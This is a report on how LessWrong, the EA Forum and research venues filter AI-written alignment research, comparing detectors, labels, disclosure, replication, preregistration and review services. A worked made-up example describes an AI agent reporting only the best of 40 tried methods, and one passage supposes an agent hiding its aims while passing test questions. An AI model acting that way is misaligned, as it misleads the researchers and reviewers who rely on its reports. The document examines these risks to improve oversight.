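### Automated alignment research

Shortly before the new policy took effect, another user argued with a moderator that labels would penalize the work the field most needs. Someone might spend weeks or months guiding an AI agent to a good alignment result, and LessWrong would give it the same label as text from a careless prompt. The author would then have to persuade people to read it despite the label, when, in this user's view, good research should be enough. The user added that the people best at directing AI agents may be outsiders without the reputation to overcome readers' suspicion.

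The user proposed that moderators filter posts by content and use the detector only as one clue. Trusted authors could get credit for AI-written posts and lose it if they posted rubbish. The moderator replied that the policy doesn't stop people from using AI for research. Language models had probably done much of the work behind a recent experimental post by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the moderator said, and that was fine. The restriction applies only to the prose, so an expert can check the agents' result and write it up.

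The user had searched the public log and found that moderators had rejected about 12 posts by hand for AI writing in six months, while LessWrong had accepted 507 posts in February alone. Manual rejections were therefore less than 1% of posts, and the user thought it would be worth letting AI-written posts reach 10% to find the good ones. The moderator told the user to read the rejected posts and see whether admitting them would improve the site.

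The figure of 12 is correct but misleading, because software made the great majority of the rejections. In an earlier argument, Habryka said that LessWrong received about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day. At that rate, 336 would have arrived in February, and admitting them all would have made 40% of the month's posts AI-written. The disagreement is about who would sort the posts, since the user was not proposing to admit them all.

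Habryka said that the moderators spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting these posts, or about a minute per post. Judging them by content would take much longer. If a fair reading takes 20 minutes and one post in 50 is valuable, finding a good one takes nearly 17 hours. If one in five is valuable, it takes less than two hours. The argument for a rule based on authorship depends heavily on how rare good AI-written posts are, and that could change quickly.

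The moderator also said that current models could not produce alignment research on their own, or at least not cheaply enough to do without a human expert. He expected a complete rethink if that changed, and thought it more than 80% likely that such work would come from AI companies first. Within the next five months, Anthropic published two trials. He was right that the work would come from an AI company, but the trials make his view of the models look out of date, at least for problems where results can be clearly scored.

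### Labels on the EA Forum

The EA Forum adopted its first policy on LLM use on May 7, 2026. In *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026), the moderators describe it as a compromise between banning AI text and leaving everything to votes. They rejected a ban because some writers find models very helpful and some readers don't mind the result. They doubted that votes would be enough because they had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. The policy therefore required authors to disclose AI-written text at the top of the post.

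Disclosure failed in two ways. Careful authors added unnecessary notes saying that they had used AI only for research or not at all, which readers had to get through before reaching the post itself. Other authors disclosed too little, posting generated text they had put almost no work into under a note claiming that they had edited it substantially and endorsed it. LessWrong's moderators complained about this same gap between what authors say about AI text and what they have done.

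On July 3 the forum switched to automatic labels. The detector Pangram now scans every post, and the site labels it partly, mostly, or almost entirely AI-written, or leaves it unlabeled. Comments and short posts called quick takes get no label. Tremlett and Francis set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text would go unlabeled, and authors can dispute a label. The moderators had found Pangram "remarkably accurate" when they used it to check disclosures, but they had no independent record of who wrote each post. Heavily edited drafts also remain hard for any detector to classify.

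Some readers wanted stricter rules. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader asked the forum to delete such posts, or at least to show the AI label on the page that lists all posts. The labels didn't appear there, so they didn't help readers choose what to open. The reader complained of 15 to 20 new posts a day, many of them long, vaguely titled and apparently written by bots. The reader wanted to give newcomers a chance but could no longer find them among the AI-written posts.

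A user named Brad disagreed. He had skimmed some of the posts the reader offered as examples and thought they contained real ideas, such as a way to direct resources to a vulnerable population. He worked more than 60 hours a week and wrote slowly, so without a model to help him draft, he often would not write at all. After about six years in the community, he felt increasingly alienated by what he saw as prejudice.

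Another user thought votes could handle the problem, because a post that is hard to assess will get little karma and few people will see it. That protects most readers, but somebody has to read a post before voting on it, and those early readers are the ones complaining. If the volunteers who used to read new posts give up, a newcomer's good post will also get little karma and go unseen.

The head of the forum's team doubted that any clear rule against AI-written posts would work. He pointed to a good post on animal welfare technology by two people who had dictated their detailed thoughts to a model and might never have written the post without it. The forum therefore removes weak posts from the front page case by case. According to its policy, fully AI-written text is "overwhelmingly likely" to be among them, so in practice a high detector score still counts against a post.

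### What the forums' own records could show

The two sides disagree about whether AI authorship predicts low quality. The EA Forum has the better data on this because every new post now has a detector score and a karma total. Its staff could compare the karma of AI-written and human-written posts of similar length and subject by authors with similar records. Labels complicate the comparison because readers may skip a labeled post without judging it. The forum had neither labels nor a disclosure rule before May 2026, so scanning posts from before then would avoid this problem.

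Comparing posts just above and just below the cutoff for a label could show how much damage the label itself does. Two posts whose scores differ by a point should be about equally good, so a large gap in karma would support Brad and Nanda. But authors can see the label while drafting and may edit a post until the label disappears, so the forum would also need to compare scores from first drafts. Karma measures popularity, so experts would also need to judge whether the claims in a sample of alignment posts were right.

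People also disagree about whether readers can recognize AI text. In the comments on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, one user said that people can't do so in controlled studies, and another replied that regular forum readers have far more practice than the average person. In 2025, a moderator was fairly confident that the team could recognize AI text but thought this might last only months. LessWrong could test readers' ability using posts by established users from before March 2026, which the site did not filter automatically. If many posts with high AI-detection scores earned good karma and drew no complaints about AI, either readers couldn't tell or they didn't mind. Raemon has seen obvious AI text reach about 20 karma, which suggests that votes alone don't reliably filter it out.

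To find out what LessWrong loses by rejecting AI-written work, experts could assess a random sample of rejected posts from its public log. They would read summaries of each post's claims and evidence, mixed with summaries of accepted posts, so that they couldn't tell from the prose which posts had been rejected. If they found nothing valuable in 200 rejected alignment posts, the true share of valuable ones would probably be below 1.5%, and the minute moderators spend on each post would seem worthwhile. If they found 20 valuable posts, about one in ten of the alignment posts LessWrong rejects would be valuable.

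The log can't include work that authors took elsewhere or never wrote. To see that work, a forum would have to allow AI-written posts. In *How much of a post are you comfortable for AI to write?* (February 2026), Michael St Jules leaned toward allowing posts written entirely by AI, tracking the results and then reassessing. The EA Forum's labels come close to such a trial, but the forum has not published any results.

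## Proposed filters and how well they work

Server and forum rules mainly limit who can post and how often, so readers still have to decide whether a posted paper is right. Carlsmith, in an essay on automating alignment research, points out that people can judge research by its output or by the process that produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone could check its derivations or learn who wrote it and how carefully they worked, and most people do some of both.

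Carlsmith thinks there will be less evidence about the research process when AI agents do the research. A researcher often has good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to get the right answer and not just to please a reviewer. This is harder to know about an agent, so people have to rely more on checking its output. How well that works depends on the type of research. People can repeat an experiment or verify a theorem, but they may have only thought and debate to evaluate an argument about how future agents will behave. Carlsmith considers the human record on such questions fairly weak, and notes that experts still disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

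### Arguments recorded as graphs

Ma's proposed blueprints would make an output easier to check. An author breaks the paper into claims, evidence and assumptions, and links them with arrows labeled "supports", "contradicts" and so on. Each item has a status, such as whether the author considers a claim supported. A reviewer who doubts a claim attaches a "risk" to it, and the author either answers the risk or changes the claim's status. Software flags faults in the structure, such as a claim marked as supported that has no evidence linked to it.

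The format could help with errors that several papers share. In the example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten reassuring papers all assumed the same theory of how AI agents behave. If each had a blueprint, the same assumption would appear in all ten, and a reader could see that the papers were not independent. This only works if researchers write the assumption down, and people tend to leave out assumptions they haven't noticed making.

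Authors do most of the extra work. If a blueprint takes ten hours to make and saves each careful reader two, it saves time overall only when more than five people check the paper. A well-known safety result would easily get that many careful readers, but an ordinary conference paper with four reviewers might not. An AI agent could make the blueprint in minutes, but if it works backward from the finished prose, its graph may be as wrong as the paper and look just as plausible.

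Ma accepts that people could fake blueprints, and that a careless author could hide the hardest step of an argument inside one large item. Splitting up an argument also doesn't remove the need for expertise. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained workers could evaluate new string theory, even if the job were divided into small tasks. Ma has built a working prototype but has not yet tested whether blueprints save readers time or help them find more errors.

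### Rerunning the code

Rerunning a paper's code can expose mismatches between the paper and the experiment. The audits of AI-run research described earlier found these mismatches hard to judge from the manuscript alone. Authors have to supply code that works on someone else's machine, and the checker pays for the computing. Ma cites a 2026 study of interpretability, a branch of alignment research, in which Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues ran the code and found failures that reviewers missed when they read only the paper.

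Bichler and Gopal describe a larger trial, in which 35 laboratories ran 936 AI agents for 12 weeks. The agents produced 936 studies with code and data, and posted them on a server that traces every reported number to an output file. In blinded comparisons, the agents' studies scored higher than recent human preprints on rigor and on how well the measurements supported the claims, but lower on novelty and significance.

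The agents also founded a journal. Its referees, who saw only the text, flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so a flag was almost no evidence that a draft was flawed. Access to the code should help referees find errors in the calculations, but not recognize when an experiment measures the wrong thing.

### Formal proof checking

Mathematics has a nearly perfect filter. An author translates a proof into a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks every step. In January 2025, Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* predicted that AI systems would soon do the translation, leaving referees to decide whether a theorem was worth publishing. By October 2026 this had largely happened. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with Lean certificates. They included a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is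 to find approximate solutions.

Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly anyone had understood any of these proofs when they appeared. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, could not read the paper without AI help. Other mathematicians can still use the theorem because Lean has checked the proof. The authors do nearly all the work, and readers only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claimed theorem.

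Proof checking can do much less for alignment, because a theorem about an AI system depends on assumptions about that system, which a proof checker can't test. Bichler and Gopal used Lean to check some of the algebra in their model of journals, but Lean can't check whether real reviewers respond to polish in the way the model assumes. Lean could also confirm the "steering threshold" from the Liz Lemma paper in seconds, but that wouldn't show that any chatbot gives advertising revenue a fixed weight. Nor can Lean check the claim that a better score on an honesty test means a more honest model, because that claim is not a theorem.

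### Replication

A second group that repeats an experiment with its own code, data and judges can catch mistakes that rerunning the original experiment would reproduce. But the second group bears the cost and usually gets little credit, so one proposal is to pay people to do it. The ERROR program, which began at the University of Bern in 2024, already pays reviewers to search published papers for mistakes, with a bonus for serious ones.

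In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. They found a significant effect in the original direction in 13, and across all 21 the effects were about half as large as first reported. Researchers who bet on the outcomes beforehand were good at predicting which experiments would fail to replicate. This suggests that a funder could find many errors by asking experts which results they doubt.

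Choosing papers at random would find fewer errors for the same money, but it would provide an estimate of the overall error rate, which alignment research lacks. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 experimental papers a year and a funder has 50 of them, chosen at random, repeated. If ten fail, the failure rate for the whole field is probably between 9% and 31%. That range is wide, but it is enough to distinguish a field with occasional errors from one where half the results are wrong. Knowing that any paper had a 5% chance of selection might also encourage authors to check their work.

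If each replication took 40 hours, 50 of them would cost $300,000 in researchers' time at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic used in its August trial. Agents at $4 an hour would cost $8,000, plus any extra computing. This saving would make routine replication realistic for small experiments. However, an agent that runs on the same model as the author may make the same choices.

### Disclosure

Disclosure is the easiest process filter to require. STOC, the theory conference, now requires authors to report how they used AI. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, questions how anyone should use this information, since authors are already responsible for errors and referees should check a proof equally carefully whether a person or an AI found it. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, adds that once committees use disclosures to evaluate people, authors will write them carefully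 and perhaps misleadingly.

Gasarch's question is a good test for any disclosure rule. A statement that AI helped with the writing mostly fails this test, but a list of discarded experiments passes because readers can use it to adjust how much they trust the reported result. Suppose an agent tries 20 useless training methods, and each has a 5% chance of looking effective by luck. The chance that at least one looks effective is 64%. A reader who saw only the successful experiment would be impressed, but would demand much stronger evidence after learning about the other 19.

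If a report names the models it used, readers can also tell whether the same one proposed the method, judged the answers and reviewed the paper, in which case the three steps could share a mistake. Publishing the prompts lets other people repeat the work and see exactly what the judge counted as deception.

Disclosure takes authors little effort if software logs their attempts automatically, but a log of 150 attempts takes a long time to read. Authors can also delete the embarrassing parts. A log kept by a third party, such as the company that provides the computing, would be harder to alter, though many authors would object to an outsider holding their unpublished work.

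### Preregistration

Researchers who preregister a study publish their plan before they see the results, so they can't quietly change the question to fit them. In a stricter version, a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever it finds. The Scientist describes a similar trial at the journal *BMC Psychology*, whose reviewers judged a finished paper's question and methods before seeing its results.

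In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues compared psychology papers published as Registered Reports, a stricter form of preregistration, with ordinary papers. Each paper's first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose preregistration for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap, but a 96% success rate is hard to believe without selective reporting.

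AI agents make preregistration quicker but also easier to fake. An agent can write a plan in minutes, but it may need only half an hour to run the experiment, so an author could run the experiment first and register the plan afterward. Anthropic's August trial prevented this by locking each agent's paper before training the model. To prevent it elsewhere, someone other than the author would have to run the final test or keep its questions secret.

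Preregistration only suits research that starts with a question. Emergent misalignment was discovered by accident, so nobody could have preregistered the discovery. Researchers could have preregistered a later test of it on a new model, and readers could reasonably demand such a test before relying on the result.

### Reputation and track records

An author's reputation takes readers no effort to use, but in Kuhle's model, when readers rely on it heavily, they ignore newcomers and don't check established authors' work. Reputation could be defined more precisely for AI agents. Carlsmith describes judging an AI's process as a problem of generalization, namely whether an agent that does well where people can check its work will also do well where they can't.

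One way to measure an agent's reliability is to give it several hundred research questions with known answers, mixed in with its ordinary work. An agent could build a track record in a week that would take a human researcher a whole career. But the record would apply only to one model with one set of instructions, and companies replace their models every few months. Questions with known answers are also likely to be easier than the rest, and an agent that recognizes them may take more care. An agent deliberately hiding its aims could do well on every test question and still mislead people on the others.

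### Three papers per candidate

Some proposals are meant to change which papers people write. Fortnow quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, plus any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test how well candidates understand those works, for instance through a blackboard talk. The proposal is mainly aimed at the incentive to produce many thin papers, which Fortnow says began before AI.

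Amstat News (2024), a magazine for statisticians, had already suggested judging faculty on a small fixed number of manuscripts. Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that German and Dutch research funders look at only a few publications per applicant, and that every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three. When a committee considers only three papers, a new one helps a candidate only if it is better than their third-best. Huiberts publishes about one paper a year and has had stable employment.

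That argument works if quality comes from effort, so that someone who writes more papers writes worse ones. But if an agent does the writing, a candidate can produce 30 papers and submit the best three. If quality varies randomly from paper to paper, the best three of 30 will be about 1.7 standard deviations above the candidate's average, compared with 0.7 for the best three of six. Producing many papers still helps the candidate, so most of the filtering has to happen in the blackboard talk.

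A committee would also need 600 hours to read three papers from each of 100 applicants, at two hours per paper. Most committees would read only the papers of shortlisted applicants, and might well choose the shortlist by counting papers. Fortnow once asked candidates for just one paper each and isn't sure that anyone always read it. The evidence for the limit is mostly experience like Huiberts's, and a comparison of people hired with and without the limit would be more convincing.

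In alignment, the limit would target authors who mass-produce papers to get jobs and fellowships. Employers could also use it to encourage work that the field lacks. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) urges mathematics committees to state in this year's job advertisements which activities they will reward. An alignment institute could reward replication without a new budget by announcing that one of a candidate's three works could be a careful replication.

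### Separate scores for soundness and importance

An exciting result can distract reviewers from weak evidence, and a sound but modest one may never be published. Some venues therefore judge soundness and importance separately. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal founded in 2022, asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, but doesn't require a paper to be important. The biology journal *eLife* publishes separate assessments of a paper's evidence and its significance.

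*Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes* (McGargill, Liu and colleagues, *PLOS Biology*, 2026) describes the most detailed recent trial, in which 18 preprints in immunology and cancer biology received 164 reviews. Reviewers first scored each paper's "Quality", meaning the rigor of its data, by answering 13 questions on a scale. After the authors had a chance to respond, the same reviewers and some new ones answered five questions about its "Impact", meaning how far it advanced understanding. Each paper's final scores were averages across reviewers, and there was no decision to accept or reject it.

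Reviewers agreed more about Quality than about Impact. This may be partly because the Quality score averages 13 answers and the Impact score only five, and averaging more answers reduces random noise. Among reviewers who gave both scores, the two had a correlation of 0.73, so a paper's Quality predicted about half of the variation in its Impact. McGargill and colleagues argue that reviewers nonetheless distinguished between the two, because 10 of the 18 papers lay outside a 95% confidence band around the line relating the scores. But that band shows only how precisely the line was estimated, so many papers would fall outside it even if their distances from the line were pure noise.

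Of the 86 participants who answered a survey, 83% found the system better than ordinary review, although they were volunteers and probably open to alternatives. Of the 11 authors, five rated the feedback better than usual, five about the same and one worse. Neither the scores nor the survey measures whether reviewers found more errors. A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews, pointed out that separating the two judgments was not new.

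Two scores would let alignment researchers sort papers by the one they need, whether they are looking for ideas or preparing an overall safety assessment. Bichler and Gopal distinguish flawed papers from marginal ones, which suggests that as AI-run experiments improve, venues should put more of their effort into judging importance, the part reviewers agree on least.

### A journal or review service for alignment

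A venue devoted to alignment could choose referees who know the field, which general conferences struggle to do. It could also review forum posts and system cards, which conferences don't.

Other fields have built such services without holding papers back. In metaresearch, the study of how research works, authors post a preprint and a service called MetaROR publishes open reviews and an editorial assessment of it. Authors can then take the reviews to a partner journal, according to RoRI's *PLOS Biology joins MetaROR as a partner journal*. *Peer Community In and Peer Community Journal* (Class, Bourguet and Guillemaud, 2026) describes a nonprofit that lets research communities review preprints free of charge and recommend the good ones. The nonprofit's own journal publishes any recommended preprint if the authors want it to.

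The main drawback is the amount of experts' time required. According to the LessWrong count, the three main machine-learning conferences accepted about 1,000 safety papers in 2026. Three reviews of each, at six hours per review, would take 18,000 hours. That is about 16 hours a year for each of the 1,100 people in McAleese's estimate of the AI safety workforce. If only 200 of them could review well, each would need to spend 90 hours, or more than two working weeks. The service would also have to handle papers that nobody accepted.

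Payment might attract more reviewers. *Fast & Fair peer review* reports a trial in which a biology journal paid reviewers under contract to work quickly. One of the trial's referees noted that it covered only two areas of biology and used rejection rates to measure the quality of editorial decisions. A similar rejection rate doesn't show that the paid reviewers rejected the right papers.

### An AI-written report put through the filters

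A made-up example shows how these filters work together. An AI agent writes a report claiming that a new training method makes a language model less deceptive. On a benchmark of 500 questions, the share of deceptive answers falls from 30% to 12%. The model that powers the agent also judges the answers, and an automated reviewer based on that model gives the report 8 out of 10.

The report has four faults. Its abstract gives the final rate as 9%, a figure left over from an earlier draft. The agent tried 40 versions of the method but mentions only the best. The judge counts an answer as deceptive only if it contains a false statement, so it misses answers that mislead by omission. The report also generalizes about deception from a single benchmark.

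| Filter | Faults it would probably expose | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | The broad conclusion | Author |
| Rerunning the code | The wrong figure in the abstract | Checker |
| Proof checker | None | Nobody, as there is no theorem |
| Replication with new questions and the same judge | The wrong figure and the effect of picking the best version | Second research group |
| Replication with human judges and other benchmarks | All except the number of versions tried | Second research group |
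| Full log of experiments | The 40 versions | Author, then reader |
| Preregistered final test on secret questions | The effect of picking the best version | Author and whoever keeps the questions |
| Soundness review by experts | The broad conclusion and perhaps the judge's definition | Reviewers |
| Three-paper limit in hiring | None | Hiring committee |

Some of the faults are more serious than others. The wrong figure in the abstract is the easiest to catch and hardly matters. If the 40 versions were equally good, picking the one with the best score would lower the measured rate by about three percentage points through luck. The true rate would then be 15%, still half the rate before training.

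The judge's narrow definition is a much more serious problem. Suppose another 4% of answers misled by omission before training and 16% did afterward, because the method taught the model to mislead without making false statements. The total rate of deception then fell only from 34% to 31%, a difference that could easily be chance. The report's main claim is wrong, even though the data are real and the code works as described.

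The agent and its reviewer share this error because they run on the same model, which equates deception with false statements. A second review by that model would probably approve the paper again. A blueprint could list "the judge recognizes deception" as an assumption, but the agent would have no reason to flag it as doubtful. A reviewer that runs on an unrelated model might do better, but it could make the same error because language models learn from much the same text.

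A person could find the problem in about an hour by reading 30 randomly chosen answers that the judge passed. About 80 of the roughly 440 passed answers are misleading, so a sample of 30 would contain five or six on average, and the chance of it containing none is less than 1%. The reader would need a broader definition of deception than the judge's, and access to the answers, which authors often don't publish. Requiring every such report to include its raw answers would take almost no effort and would make this check possible.

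### The case against more filtering

Every filter also stops some sound papers, and the losses accumulate. If a paper had to pass five independent filters and each let through 90% of sound papers, only 59% of sound papers would pass all five. If reviewers were harder on papers that contradict accepted results, and each filter let through 75% of the sound ones, only 24% of those would pass all five. Readers would then see more agreement in the literature than the evidence justifies. In Kuhle's model, this can make a summary of the literature repeat an AI system's mistake.

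Filters also take time. McGargill and colleagues put the average wait from journal submission to acceptance at about six months, and a new language model can be out of date by then. The paper on emergent misalignment took longer than that to pass review at *Nature*.

People with connections get through these filters more easily. In the Discovery Stack pilot, 8.6% of invited reviewers with no link to the project agreed to take part, compared with 53% when advisory board members wrote to people they knew. A review service that depends on personal requests will find reviewers sooner for authors whose friends run it. The proposed hiring limit similarly favors established researchers, because it doesn't cap earlier work. A senior candidate could still submit 40 papers from before July 2026, while a new graduate might have only three that count.

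Wang and colleagues warn that safeguards often move work and errors to other people, and that a venue adopting a safeguard is no evidence that it works. A disclosure rule, for example, saves a referee time only if it lets the referee skip something. Submission numbers can also mislead in both directions. Bichler and Gopal show that a stricter policy can attract fewer genuine papers and still lead authors to do more substantive work, so a drop in good submissions doesn't always mean the policy has failed.

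Many of these losses are smaller if a filter adds information to a paper instead of blocking it. MetaROR and Peer Community In both review preprints that are already public, so a dissenting paper stays available during review. Busy readers may still skip papers without reviews, and a newcomer's paper is likely to wait longest for one. A service could reduce this problem by randomly choosing some of the papers it reviews.
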